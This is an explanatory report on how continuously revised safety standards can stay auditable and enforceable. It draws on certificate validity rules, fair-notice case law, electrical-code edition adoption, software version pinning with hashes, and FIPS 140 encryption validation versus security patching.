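# Keeping Continuously Updated Safety Standards Auditable and Stable

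## Why changing safety rules are hard to certify, audit and enforce

A safety standard sets out what a product or organisation must do to count as acceptably safe. Some standards rarely need revision. The load that a steel bolt must bear depends on physics, so a test written decades ago may still be the right one. Standards that deal with attackers or fast-developing technology go out of date without continual revision. *Security Evaluation and Certification* (2024), a set of lecture slides from the Austrian firm Yagoba, describes traditional criteria as usually static, because physical laws do not change, and cybersecurity criteria as dynamic, because attacks evolve. Safety requirements for artificial intelligence (AI) mostly resemble the cybersecurity kind.

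Frequent revision makes a standard harder to use. In a hypothetical case, a testing company certifies a customer-service chatbot in January against a rulebook, meaning the whole set of requirements that applies to it. One rule requires the chatbot to refuse every request on a published list of known attacks. This is a live list, meaning that its publisher updates it often while the rule that refers to it stays the same. By June the list has changed eighty times. In April the chatbot gave a customer dangerous advice in response to an attack added to the list in March. Now a hospital that may buy the chatbot asks whether it is still certified, the injured customer's lawyer asks what the maker had to do in April, and a regulator asks another auditor to check the January test. The June list alone is not enough to answer the hospital or the lawyer, or to check the test.

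### Certificates need a named version

Certification is a third party's written statement that a product or organisation meets a named set of requirements. The formal wording comes from ISO/IEC 17000, an international vocabulary standard, which the European data-infrastructure project Gaia-X reproduces in its glossary. Gaia-X's *Certification* defines the term as a "third-party attestation", and its *Attestation* defines an attestation as a statement, based on a decision, that someone has demonstrated "fulfilment of specified requirements". Conformity assessment is the testing, inspection or review used to reach that decision. The British standards body BSI notes that the maker, the buyer or an outsider can carry it out, but only an outsider's statement counts as certification.

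The important word in the definition is "specified". A claim that a product meets the requirements means little until a reader can find out which requirements, and that takes version pinning: fixing a rule, product or test to one identified version, so that later changes do not apply until someone adopts them. Certifiers can be very strict about this on the product side. Under Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, a certificate for version 1.0 no longer applies once the product becomes version 1.0.1, according to CC Users Forum's *What happens when a certified product changes?*

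Even if a product never changes, its certificate gives little assurance about its future security. The Common Criteria Development Board (CCDB) accepts in *Certificate validity* (2021) that certificates are "technically valid" only at the moment of issue, because nobody can predict how attack methods will develop. Common Criteria certificates once had no end date, so buyers could not tell whether an old one still meant anything. A resolution that took effect in June 2019 limited their validity, and the default is now five years. CCDB calls this "administrative validity". It determines how long a certificate stays on the public list, not how long the product will resist attack. A maker who wants another five years must pass a re-assessment against current attacks.

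PSA Certified, which certifies the security of hardware and software, chose not to expire its certificates. Each one records the evaluation date and the exact versions evaluated, and the scheme warns readers that confidence in the certificate will diminish with time. Whether or not certificates expire, the buyer has to judge how far to trust them. In June, the hospital can rely on the chatbot's certificate for what was true in January, but it must find out for itself what has changed since.

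### Courts need fair notice

To punish a company, a regulator has to show what the rule was on the day of the conduct and that the company could have known it. The Supreme Court of the United States called fair notice a fundamental principle of the legal system in *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2012). The case concerned programs that aired before the Commission, the US broadcasting regulator, changed its indecency rule. Its 2001 guidance treated a passing swear word as less likely to be indecent than a repeated one. In 2002 and 2003, guests at two awards shows on Fox swore in unscripted remarks, and an ABC drama showed about seven seconds of nudity. In 2004 the Commission reversed itself in a separate case and held that a single expletive could break the law. It then applied the new reading to the older broadcasts and fined 45 ABC stations $27,500 each,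 about $1.2 million in all.

In 2009 the Court ruled that the Commission could change its policy if it acknowledged the change and had good reasons for it. But in 2012 the Court set aside the orders against Fox and ABC because the Commission had applied its new policy to broadcasts made under the old one, which "gave no notice" that such brief moments could be violations.

A rulebook that changes daily can satisfy this principle if every change has an effective date, the day it becomes binding, which may be later than its publication date. In the chatbot case, the chatbot was in breach in April if the March entry bound makers at once, but not if they had sixty days to adapt. If the publisher overwrote an undated web page each morning, both sides would be left arguing about what the page had contained. The January certificate would not settle the argument either, because under a note to the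 ISO/IEC definition, a statement of conformity "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees".

### Auditors need kept records

An audit is reproducible if another auditor could repeat it later from the records and reach the same verdict. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes this as a norm for outside audits of the leading AI developers. Auditors would record their procedures, evidence, criteria and the reasoning behind key judgements in enough detail for an outsider to verify the results.

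Financial auditors already work under a rule of this sort. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its standard *AS 1215* requires a file from which an experienced auditor with no connection to the job can understand what the first auditor did, when, and with what result. The auditor must complete the file within 14 days of releasing the report, keep it for seven years and delete nothing from it. Anyone who adds a document later must record the date, their name and the reason. To document a sample of invoices, it is enough to note that the sample began at invoice 452 and took every 40th invoice after it, because a stranger could then draw the same sample. The PCAOB also publishes the version of the standard that takes effect on December 15, 2026 separately from the previous one, so an inspector in 2030 will be able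 to tell which version applied to a given audit.

An audit is harder to repeat than to understand, though. A second financial auditor can reread the invoice, but a second auditor of the chatbot has to rerun the test, which requires the January model, its settings and the January list. If the maker has overwritten the model, the test can't be repeated, even with good notes.

The length of time an audit covers also matters. The international standard for auditing outsourced services, adopted in Malaysia as the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organization* (2022), provides for two kinds of report. A "type 1" report covers whether the organisation's controls were in place and suitably designed on a single date. A "type 2" report covers a whole period and adds tests of whether the controls worked throughout. For a type 2 report, the organisation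 must also describe relevant changes to its system during the period, and the auditor may not reduce testing because the previous year's results were good. American practice has the same two types, and type 2 reports there commonly cover 12 months but can cover from six to 18, according to Wolf & Company's *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports*.

The January test of the chatbot was an audit of one day. An auditor covering January to June would instead check whether, each time the list changed, the maker retested the chatbot and fixed what failed within the time allowed. This kind of audit suits changing rules much better, but it costs more because the auditor needs every version of the list and the date each took effect. It also provides evidence about the maker's habits, and a maker with excellent habits may still be selling a chatbot that fails the current list. The auditor has no duty to keep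 checking the controls after the date of the report.

### The four things that change

People often speak of a certificate going "out of date" as if that were one event. At least four different things can move:

- The rule. The rulebook's authors add a requirement, tighten one or withdraw one.
- The product. The maker ships an update, and the version that passed is no longer the version on sale.
- The test. The rule still reads "must refuse known attacks", but the laboratory now tries 480 of them instead of 400.
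- The threat. Attackers find a new method, and for a while nobody has written it down anywhere.

An audit verdict depends on the first three of these and on the evidence that the auditor collected. In symbols:

verdict = f(rule version, product version, test version, evidence)

Nobody can repeat the audit without all four inputs. Suppose the second auditor has the January rule, the January chatbot and the first auditor's logs, but only the June test. If the chatbot fails, the second auditor cannot tell whether the first auditor made a mistake or the test just got harder.

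The formula does not include the threat. A new method of attack makes the January verdict less useful to anyone deciding whether to use the chatbot, even though the verdict is no less correct. Good records can therefore show that a verdict was right when the auditor gave it, but not whether the product is safe now, which a buyer also wants to know.

### How fast a verdict can go stale

A small invented example gives a feel for the speeds involved. Say the rulebook changes once a day, and each change has a 2% chance of altering a given product's verdict. The chance that the verdict has survived every one of n changes is then 0.98 multiplied by itself n times:

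P(n) = 0.98^n

The chance that the certificate still holds is about 55% after 30 days, falls below one half on day 35, and is about 0.06%, or one in 1,600, after a year. For a certificate to have a 90% chance of lasting the year under daily changes, each change could have at most about a 0.03% chance of invalidating it.

The calculation assumes that the changes are independent, that they all carry the same risk, and that the maker does nothing in response, none of which is quite true. Suppose half of all products lack the feature that the changes concern and so run no risk, while the other half run a 4% risk each day. The average risk is still 2%, but about 65% of certificates survive the month and about 50% survive the year, whereas the simple formula predicts that almost none survive the year. A maker who fixes each failure promptly does better still. The formula also counts only unbroken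 runs, so a product that failed on day 10 and passed again on day 12 counts as lost.

A small risk per change adds up quickly over many changes, so a certificate's chance of lasting the year depends heavily on how many changes could affect the product. If only five of the year's 365 changes could, each with a 2% risk, that chance is about 90%. Brundage and colleagues expect audit conclusions about AI systems to become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks", which is a judgement rather than a measured rate. They propose "live certification", in which each certificate lists its conditions, such as the model version and the safety configuration, and loses standing when one of them changes materially. They concede that the field has not agreed on what counts as material.

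### What a frozen rule costs

A rule that never changed would avoid all of these difficulties, but it can become outdated, as American workplace safety law shows. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, sets legal limits on how much of a chemical workplace air may contain. It issued most of them soon after a 1970 law created its powers, and took many of them from a list that a private scientific association had published in 1968. ISHN's *OSHA* (2015) reported that, as of November 2015, 95% of the limits had not changed since 1971. Safety+Health's *Reaching the limit on PELs* recounts that OSHA updated or created hundreds of limits at once in the late 1980s, but a federal appeals court struck them all down, partly because the agency had not properly explained what was wrong with the existing ones.

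OSHA's 1971 exposure limits are still binding, although the agency describes many of them as outdated and warns that some exposures may be hazardous even where the employer complies. It publishes newer limits from other bodies beside its own and recommends that employers consider them. Auditors can easily check compliance with limits that stay the same for decades, but a worker can still fall ill in a workplace that passes.

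A law can cite one dated edition of an outside document (a static reference) or cite the document "as amended" (a dynamic reference). A dynamic reference to the association's list would have kept the limits current, but it would not have been a simple solution. The association sets its values on health grounds alone and does not think governments should turn them into legal standards without weighing cost and feasibility.

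AI safety requirements face both dangers at once because they come in layers that change at different speeds. A law takes years because a legislature has to draft, negotiate and pass it. A company can revise its own safety policy in months because only its management has to agree. An engineer can add a question to a test set or a pattern to a filter within days of seeing a new attack. One audit may have to cover all of these layers, since ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) allow auditors to combine statutes, published standards and an organisation's own policies as criteria. Brundage and colleagues would give each layer its own schedule. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review new releases and serious incidents as they happen, and leave the fastest-changing parts, such as a system's configuration and day-to-day behaviour, to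 continuous automated monitoring. A single expiry date does not suit every layer, since twelve months may be reasonable for a company's incident-response procedure but far too long for its filters.

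## Version pinning in law and in software

Legislatures and agencies take many of their technical rules from standards that private bodies publish and revise. Each time, they must choose between a static reference, which excludes later revisions, and a dynamic one, which includes them. Congressional Research Service (2025) describes US federal policy as generally favouring privately developed standards over government-written ones. Bremer (2022), in a teaching guide for law professors, reports more than 17,000 references to private standards in federal regulations.

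### The National Electrical Code

The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private body, publishes a new edition of the National Electrical Code, the main American rulebook for wiring buildings, every three years. The code has no legal force until a state or city adopts it, and they normally adopt a particular year's edition. City of Eudora's *Electrical Code*, an ordinance of a small Kansas city, defines "Electrical Code" as the 2020 edition with the city's own amendments. The law in Eudora therefore stayed the same when NFPA published its 2023 and 2026 editions.

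Each state moves at its own pace, so several editions are in force at once. In early December 2026, the *NEC Adoption List*, maintained by the electrician training company Mike Holt Enterprises, showed six editions in force, from 2008 to 2026. Ten states were on the 2026 edition (counting Washington, which switches on December 31), 18 on the 2023 edition and 14 on the 2020 edition. Tennessee was on the 2017 edition, the District of Columbia on 2014 and Indiana on 2008. The other six states had no statewide edition and mostly left the choice to local governments.

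An electrical contractor who works on commercial buildings in both Indiana and Ohio needs the 2008 edition of the National Electrical Code for Indiana and the 2023 edition for Ohio. Indiana applies the 2017 edition to houses, so a contractor who works on both houses and commercial buildings there needs two editions.

Moving to a new edition takes work as well. The Minnesota Department of Labor and Industry's *NEC 2026 Adoption Review Committee Change Summary* (2025) goes through the new edition change by change. Some entries are tiny, such as a note that the marking "SVC" means the same as "suitable for use on the line side of service equipment", but the committee still had to look at each one. It was finishing its cost analysis in January 2026, according to the department's minutes. The edition took effect in Minnesota that August, a year after its release, which is fast by American standards.

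### The federal edition rule

Federal agencies must pin each outside publication they incorporate by reference to a specific edition. *Incorporation by Reference* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2018), the text of part 51 of title 1, says that a reference is "limited to the edition of the publication that is approved" and that "[f]uture amendments or revisions of the publication are not included."

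In the proposed rule, the agency summarises the document and explains how the people affected can get it. It asks the Director of the Federal Register, the government's official journal, for approval at least 20 working days before submitting the final rule for publication. The rule must give the document's title, date, edition, author, publisher and identification number, and the agency must deposit a copy with the Director's office. To adopt a later edition, the agency publishes a notice, amends the regulation and deposits the new text. An auditor needs the deposited copy years later, when the publisher may no longer sell the old edition.

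In 1979 the Office of the Federal Register found that numerous regulations cited superseded documents while agencies were enforcing the later editions. A company that followed the edition named in the regulation could have broken the rule that inspectors were applying. The Office decided that the best remedy was to withdraw every existing approval and make agencies reapply.

A pinned text may also cost money to read. Bremer (2013), in *Incorporation by Reference*, lists the American toy safety standard at $71 and its European equivalent at about $379. ASTM, which publishes the American standard, earned about $35 million of its $54 million operating revenue in 2010 from publications, so free access would threaten the income that pays for the standards. Congress nevertheless barred the pipeline safety agency, starting in 2013, from citing documents that were not free online. Some publishers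 have since compromised by letting people read standards on a website but not print or download them.

### Dated standards in the EU's Official Journal

EU product law pins standards more loosely. The legislation states essential requirements in general terms. A European standards body then writes a "harmonised standard" that describes one way to meet them, and the European Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal of the European Union. Authorities must then presume that a product built to the standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. CEcheck's *Harmonised standards*, an unofficial guide, explains that this presumption begins only when the reference is published, and that the published entry names a dated edition and any restrictions. The EU AI Act uses the same technique.

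According to the European Commission's *Harmonised standards*, manufacturers may choose a technical solution other than the listed edition, but they must then demonstrate compliance without the presumption of conformity. A firm that considers the listed edition out of date can therefore build to a newer one and provide the extra proof, whereas an electrician in Indiana needs the state's permission to depart from the 2008 code.

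The presumption has limits. *Presumption of conformity*, published by KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standard-setting, warns that even a listed standard may not cover every necessary aspect. The European Commission's *Summary of references of harmonised standards published in the Official Journal* (2025), which covers pressure equipment such as boilers, shows withdrawn references beside current ones, so a boiler maker facing a claim over an old product can trace which edition the Commission had listed.

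### Private lawmaking and stale law

A dynamic reference would save legislators and agencies the work of updating. The classic American objection to it comes from *State v. Crawford*, a case about this same electrical code. A Kansas law said "All electric wiring shall be in accordance with the national electrical code", without naming an edition, and prosecutors charged theatre operators who had not enclosed their wiring in conduit or armoured cable. Dawson (1919) wrote for the Kansas Supreme Court that the provision was void.

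The court's reasoning concerned consent and notice. Only the legislature could make law, and citizens could petition its committees but had no such access to a private conference of underwriters and electricians that met "here, there or anywhere in North America". The average property owner also had no practical way to learn what the code required, and someone who paid to comply might find that the association had met again and changed the rules. Dawson wrote that if the legislature wanted a rule from the code, it should copy the rule out and pass it like any other law.

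Bremer makes the modern version of the argument, as it applies to federal agencies. With a fixed edition, everyone can know what the law is at a given time. The agency also has to judge each revision for itself, which matters because the next edition of a good standard may not be good. An automatic update would deprive the public of the chance to comment that federal law normally requires before a regulation changes.

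Pinned references go stale, as agencies themselves acknowledge. Bremer quotes OSHA as finding that the standards it cites "quickly become out of date", after which employers struggle to obtain the old editions. Bremer recommends that agencies sit on the committees that write the standards, as the federal energy regulator does with the body that writes business standards for gas and electricity companies. The regulator's staff then know what changes are coming and can influence them. This makes each new edition easier to review, but an agency still has to carry out a new rulemaking to adopt it.

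Courts have split, most visibly over the American Medical Association's guides, which doctors use to rate permanent injuries as a percentage. Many states use those ratings to set compensation for injured workers, and a new edition can change the result drastically. In *Hill v. American Medical Response* (2018), one doctor rated the same worker's impairment at 31.8% under the fifth edition and 8% under the sixth. The Supreme Court of Oklahoma upheld mandatory use of the sixth.

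Pennsylvania required doctors to use "the most recent edition" of the AMA guides. WorkCompWriter's *Pennsylvania High Court Strikes Down Use of “Most Recent” AMA Guides* (2017) reports that the state's supreme court struck down the provision because the state constitution gives all legislative power to the General Assembly. In a separate opinion in *Protz, M., Aplt. v. WCAB (Derry Area SD)*, Saylor (2017) agreed, but with the qualification that future medical texts could not bind citizens "at least in the absence of" some ongoing legislative or administrative review. In 2018 the legislature passed the provision again, this time specifying the second printing of the sixth edition, dated April 2009.

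Other courts have accepted almost identical wording. Baca (1996), in *Madrid v. St. Joseph Hosp*, upheld New Mexico's mandatory reference to the latest AMA guides, partly because a respected body had written them for its own purposes rather than to make law for New Mexico. The opinion also cited legislatures' lack of expertise and the judgement that doctors still exercise when they apply the guides. Berch, in *Gutierrez v. Industrial Commission of Arizona*, upheld Arizona's reference to the "most recent edition" on a narrower ground, because the rule said that doctors "should" use it "if applicable" and so did not require them to. In a 1997 case that the Supreme Court of Oklahoma cites, North Dakota's court avoided the question by reading "current edition" to mean the one current when the legislature passed the law. WorkCompWriter's *As to AMA Guides, is There an Alternative to Protz?* (2021)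 describes how, at the federal level, a Labor Department review board accepted a mandatory reference to the latest guides in a law on injured dock workers.

These rulings give no single test, but they suggest which rules are most open to challenge. A daily list that a private body writes specifically for regulators, and that binds companies automatically, would be the hardest to defend. It would lack the independent purpose that helped in New Mexico, the discretion that saved Arizona's rule and the public review that Saylor had in mind. A list that a public agency reviews, or that companies may depart from if they give reasons, would be easier to defend.

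### How software developers pin

Software developers face the same choice many times a day. A modern program may contain hundreds of packages, pieces of code that other people wrote and keep changing. Suppose the chatbot maker from the earlier example uses a package called textfilter. Pinning it takes three steps.

1. The publisher numbers each release. Under a common convention, 2.4.1 becomes 2.4.2 for a small fix, 2.5.0 for a new feature and 3.0.0 for a change that may break programs that depend on it. The chatbot maker can then ask for a range, such as any version from 2.4.1 up to but not including 3.0.0. This is a dynamic reference with a limit. Two engineers who build the chatbot a week apart may get different code.
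2. An installation tool chooses a version within the range and records the choice in a lock file. The lock file lists the exact version of every package, including the packages that textfilter itself needs. Later builds use the lock file and ignore newer releases until someone updates it.
3. The tool also records a cryptographic hash of each package, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. At the next installation it calculates the hash again, and it stops if the two differ.

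The third step is necessary because a version number is a label that can be moved to different code. In March 2025 an attacker took over tj-actions/changed-files, a tool that more than 23,000 software projects used, and moved its existing version labels to malicious code that exposed passwords and keys. Projects that referenced the tool by version number got the malicious code, while those that had already pinned it by hash kept the old code.

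SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same number, and changing one comma changes about half the bits. If the outputs behave like random numbers, the chance that a particular different file has the same hash is

1 / 2^256, or about 1 in 10^77.

Cheating would be easier, since any two files with matching hashes would do. Among n files there are about n²/2 pairs, so a match becomes likely after roughly 2^128 attempts, or about 3 × 10^38. That is still far out of reach, unless the function has a weakness, as the older function SHA-1 did. In 2017 researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. A record meant to last decades should therefore name its hash function, and its keeper should add a hash from a newer function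 before the old one fails.

To strengthen the audit record, the auditor of the January chatbot can write down one hash each for the rulebook, the chatbot, the test and the file of evidence. If a second auditor's copies give the same four hashes, both auditors have identical files. This works only for files that the auditor can obtain. Someone who can use an AI model only over the internet cannot hash it, and has to trust the provider's statement that a dated version has not changed.

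A matching hash proves only that two files are identical. In 2018 the maintainer of event-stream, a popular JavaScript package, handed it over to a stranger, who released a version that brought in code for stealing bitcoin. The hashes matched for everyone who installed that version, because they received exactly the file the stranger had published.

A matching file may also be out of date. The 2018 volume containing the federal edition rule carries a digital signature, which combines a hash with proof of who signed it. The Government Publishing Office uses this signature to attest that nobody has altered the file since publication. The signature would still be valid if Congress had abolished the rule in 2019.

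### A text that changes daily and can still be cited

The HTML Living Standard shows that a text can change constantly and still be citable. WHATWG, an industry group steered by Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, maintains this standard, which defines the language of web pages. The editors gave up numbered editions and change the text whenever they agree on an improvement, often several times a week. The main page shows the current text and the date of its last update.

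WHATWG keeps a full history of that page. Each change has its own hash and a snapshot of the whole standard as it stood after the change, so an author who cites a snapshot points permanently to one exact text. WHATWG tells browser makers to build from the live page and treats the snapshots only as a record. Twice a year it also publishes a frozen draft, because companies' patent lawyers want a fixed text before they make commitments about it.

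American regulations have a similar live text in the eCFR, the continuously updated online version of the federal code. In June 2026, its page *When will the Director approve a publication?* (2014) showed one date for how current the text was and another, in December 2022, for the last amendment to that part of the code. The site carries a warning that it is not the official legal edition.

Snapshots of a safety rule would provide a record of each version, but they would not give fair notice of changes. Browser makers can adopt a change to HTML whenever they like, without being fined for delay. A regulator who used daily snapshots would still need effective dates and a way to stop a bad change before it became binding.

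### Known faults stay in place

The main weakness of pinning is that a pinned version keeps its faults. If the publisher of textfilter finds a security hole in version 2.4.1 and fixes it in 2.4.2, the chatbot maker's builds will keep installing 2.4.1, as the lock file specifies. Every build will contain the hole even though every hash matches. Tools can compare a lock file with lists of known flaws and propose an update, but somebody still has to test and accept it.

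Pinning an edition in law has the same effect over much longer periods. Citel's *Where is the National Electrical Code in effect as of 2025* (2025) gives September 1, 2022 as the date the 2023 electrical code became available for adoption. Among the 18 states now on that edition, the median wait from then until it took effect was 34 months, nearly the whole three years between editions. Wisconsin took exactly four years, by which time the 2026 edition had been out for a year. Pennsylvania moved to the 2020 edition in January 2026, more than six years after its publication. The median excludes states that have already moved to the 2026 edition, skipped the 2023 edition or not yet adopted it, so it doesn't describe the country as a whole.

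Adoption does not seem to be getting much faster. Newark's *2026 National Electrical Code* records that nine states had the 2020 edition in effect in February 2021, about 17 months after it became available. In early December 2026, about 16 months after the 2026 edition was released, nine states were using it. A state can catch up quickly once it decides to. The State of Oklahoma's *National Electrical Code Adoptions* shows that the 2017 edition took effect only in September 2021, but the 2020 edition followed a year later and the 2023 edition a year after that. The log gives the dates each edition took effect and was replaced, which is what a court or auditor needs. Mike Holt Enterprises dates Oklahoma's latest change a year later than the state does, which is a good reason to rely on the official record.

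Some references are simply neglected. In December 2024, Kansas Administrative Regulations still adopted the 1997 edition of the National Electrical Safety Code, a separate rulebook for power lines. An old edition isn't necessarily dangerous, but whoever keeps one goes without any improvements made since. Eaton argues that projects under outdated codes often fall short of minimum safety requirements, though it sells electrical equipment and has an interest in newer codes.

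Delaying an update sometimes protects people. Developers whose lock files held an older version of event-stream never received the code that stole bitcoin. But a pin blocks necessary updates as well as harmful ones, and it lasts until somebody reviews it. An expiry date would force that review, as the five-year limit on Common Criteria certificates does for products.

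## Certified encryption software and the patches that void its certificate

US federal agencies must protect sensitive data with certified encryption products, and each certificate covers only one exact version. Agencies must also patch known security flaws, but a patch creates a new version that the certificate does not cover.

The certificates come from the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), which the US standards agency NIST runs jointly with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. The programme checks products against FIPS 140, a federal standard for cryptographic modules. A module is the hardware or software that encrypts, signs and generates keys within a defined boundary, and it is usually a small part of a larger product. Before the programme began in 1995, each government office had to assess encryption products for itself, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic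 Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2024).

### What a certificate covers

The maker hires an independent, accredited laboratory to test the module. CMVP reviews the laboratory's report and issues the certificate, which it calls a validation. A recent example in NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016) is certificate 5581, for a module used by programs written in the Go language. It lists the version of the standard (FIPS 140-3), the security level, the approved algorithms and an end date of November 12, 2031. It also includes a caveat that the certificate applies only when the module runs in its approved mode.

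A certificate also lists the exact module version and the operating environment in which the laboratory tested it. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, warns that running the same module on a different operating-system kernel falls outside the tested configuration. Under certain conditions, the programme lets a maker or user declare that the module still works on the other kernel, but the laboratory has not tested it there.

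FIPS 140-3, the standard behind the certificate, mixes static and dynamic references. It takes its main requirements from the 2012 edition of an international standard but applies the latest revisions of several NIST supplements. NIST used to print the approved algorithms in those supplements, but according to *CMVP-Approved Security Functions and Methods*, it moved them to web pages so that it could update them more quickly.

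### How long validation takes

NIST's *Modules In Process List* gives each module's status and the date that status began. On November 30, 2026, it contained 181 modules, 172 of them listed by name. Only 13 of the named modules were waiting for a review to begin, nine of them for less than five weeks. The other four, all storage drives from one maker, had been waiting since 2025. A review can't start until the laboratory pays NIST's fee, so NIST may not have caused that delay.

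The queue used to be much longer. Lawlor (2025), in slides from a testing laboratory, put the wait at about 13 to 15 months in October 2025 and reported that CMVP aimed to clear the queue by mid-2026. CMVP has nearly done so, but the review itself still takes months. SafeLogic's *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Enters CMVP Queue* (2026) announced that the company's module had reached CMVP on May 19, 2026. More than six months later, CMVP and the laboratory were still resolving comments on it. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* records that an Intel module spent 341 days on the list before its review ended in May 2026, including 250 days waiting for the review to begin.

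The government's review is also only the last stage. Version 3.5 of OpenSSL, a free encryption library that much of the internet relies on, came out in April 2025. Its module received a certificate in November 2026, about 19 months later by Hurst's count.

### One flaw, step by step

OpenSSL keeps its certified code in a separate module, so users can update the rest of the library without changing that code. A flaw found in the module itself in 2023 (public identifier CVE-2023-1255) could crash programs that used a particular encryption mode on 64-bit ARM processors. OpenSSL rated its severity as low.

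- **April 20, 2023.** OpenSSL disclosed the flaw.
- **May 29, 2023.** OpenSSL (2023) announced that NIST had validated version 3.0.8 of the module. This version fixed two older flaws but still contained the new one.
- **May 30, 2023.** OpenSSL released version 3.0.9, which fixed the new flaw but had no certificate.
- **January 23, 2024.** OpenSSL (2024) announced that the certificate now covered version 3.0.9 as well.

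For 238 days, anyone who needed a certified OpenSSL 3.0 module on those processors had to choose between the certified version, which contained the flaw, and the fixed version, which was not certified. A user who never used the affected encryption mode could safely keep the old version. The certificate did not help other users decide which risk was greater.

NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016, updated December 2026) states that the old version keeps its validation and the patched one has none, because the changed code is untested. NIST strongly recommends patching anyway, then submitting the new version for a fast re-examination. But it leaves the decision to each organisation, because the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP) has neither the information nor the authority to make it.

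Sometimes there is a third choice, which is to work around the flaw. OpenSSL's *CVEs and the FIPS provider* lists five later flaws that affect the certified 3.0.9 module and gives a workaround for each. One flaw leaks information through the time it takes to compute a type of digital signature, and the advice is to avoid such signatures where an attacker could be running software in the same data centre. A workaround keeps the certificate intact, but somebody has to know about it and be able to apply it. Hurst notes that a company that bought a finished product may have no source code and no way to replace the module, so it must wait for the manufacturer.

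The separate component does make this choice come up less often. OpenSSL's page lists 99 flaws found since version 3.0.0, and only nine affect the module. Users could fix nearly all the others without losing the certificate.

### Faster recertification

Thales' *Reconciling Vulnerability Responses Within FIPS 140 Security Certifications* (2018) describes how a group of makers, laboratories and NIST staff designed a quicker way to approve security patches. *Zen or the Art of FIPS Certificate Maintenance*, by the testing laboratory atsec, explains how the process worked under the older standard, FIPS 140-2. If a patch fixed a flaw on the CVE list, the laboratory reran the relevant tests and NIST waived its fee. NIST then added the new version to the existing certificate without extending its end date. If more than 30% of the security-relevant parts had changed, the module needed a full validation.

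FIPS 140-3 has a similar route for patches, one of 12 kinds of submission in the 2024 manual. Others cover a new operating environment or a new brand name on an unchanged module.

These routes save work, but they are not always quick. By 2023 NIST was accepting FIPS 140-2 submissions only to update existing certificates, so OpenSSL's patched module must have gone through one of the lighter routes. The update still took nearly eight months, although OpenSSL and its laboratory may have spent part of that time on preparation.

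Algorithm testing is the most automated part of certification. A NIST server sends a module test inputs and compares the outputs with known correct answers. Once a maker has set this up, the maker can repeat the test for every release. The test can't show whether the module erases old keys properly or gets its random numbers from a good source, so people still review those parts. NIST has drafted a guide to automating more of that review, and ThreatCluster's *NIST Modernizes Cryptographic Module Validation Program* gives June 1, 2026 as the deadline for comments on it.

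NIST has also tried a less thorough review. Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue* reports that only 19 modules had completed FIPS 140-3 validation by early 2024, when CMVP decided to offer provisional certificates. atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* (2024) says these certificates lasted two years instead of five and gave less assurance because the review was less rigorous. NIST planned to return to normal certificates in 2025, once the queue had shortened.

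### FedRAMP's rule on updates

FedRAMP, the federal programme that vets commercial cloud services, changed what counts as acceptable instead of trying to speed up certification. *Strengthening the Use of Cryptography to Secure Federal Cloud Systems* (2024) proposed that providers patch security flaws "as a first priority". FedRAMP's board approved the policy in January 2025.

The policy, FedRAMP (2025), distinguished two ways of receiving software. A "validated module stream" delivers only certified versions, while an "update stream" delivers the latest patches whether or not anyone has certified them. FedRAMP generally preferred the update stream. If a newer version would remove a known flaw, the provider had to install it promptly where feasible, certified or not. To keep certification from lapsing, the provider also had to keep proof that each new major version had been submitted to CMVP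 within six months of release. FedRAMP accepted that keeping the certified version despite its flaw could be the smaller risk, for example where other defences already blocked the attack.

Under the current rule, in FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026), a provider with a Class D certification "MUST use cryptographic modules or update streams of cryptographic modules" whose validation is still active when protecting federal customer data. For some other classes, the rule uses "SHOULD" or "MAY". The page does not repeat the six-month deadline, so an update could now differ more from the version that a laboratory tested.

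FedRAMP added a limit in October 2026. If an update introduces a new algorithm, that algorithm does not count as covered. Suppose a provider runs an uncertified update that fixes a bug and adds ML-KEM, a key-agreement method that should resist quantum computers. The provider may rely on the update for the older algorithms, but not for ML-KEM.

An auditor can audit compliance with this rule because providers must list the modules they use and state whether each is validated or an update of a validated one. The rule also has an identifier, a dated log of changes and separate effective dates for new and existing certifications. The auditor checks that the version in use descends from a certified one. This gives less assurance than a certificate for that version, because the latest code may not have had independent testing.

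### Strictness or patching first

NIST has long held that unvalidated encryption gives data no protection. Encryption can fail without any visible sign. In 2006 a developer of Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, removed some lines from its copy of OpenSSL because a testing tool had flagged them. The change removed almost all the randomness from new keys, leaving about 32,768 possibilities for each type of key, few enough for an attacker to try them all. The software still appeared to work, and nobody announced the problem until May 2008.

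Comparing the algorithms' outputs with known answers would not have caught the Debian mistake, because the algorithms still worked correctly. According to Lawlor's slides, validation today also includes reviews of the source code and the source of randomness, either of which might have caught it.

The argument for patching first is that attackers can read about a known flaw as easily as defenders can. FedRAMP adds that keeping a module at its certified version often forces a provider to keep old versions of other software too, which have their own flaws. It gives no figures for how often this happens.

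Certified products have also had serious flaws. 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) gives several examples. One is a YubiKey, a small device for logging in, whose flaw came from the self-tests that FIPS requires. The article still defends certification as a minimum for buyers, because certification drove many worthless encryption products off the market.

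OpenSSL's list of flaws allows a rough comparison, for one product, between patching and waiting for certification. Eight of the flaws affected a version of the module that had a certificate at some point, so users who stayed on that version kept the flaw or needed a workaround. Two others appeared only in newer versions that never had a certificate, so users who waited for certification avoided them. The count favours patching, but one of those two flaws, a memory error introduced in 2022, could have let an attacker take over some servers, while the flaw in the worked example could only crash a program. Ten flaws in one library are too few to settle the matter, especially since they differ so much in severity.

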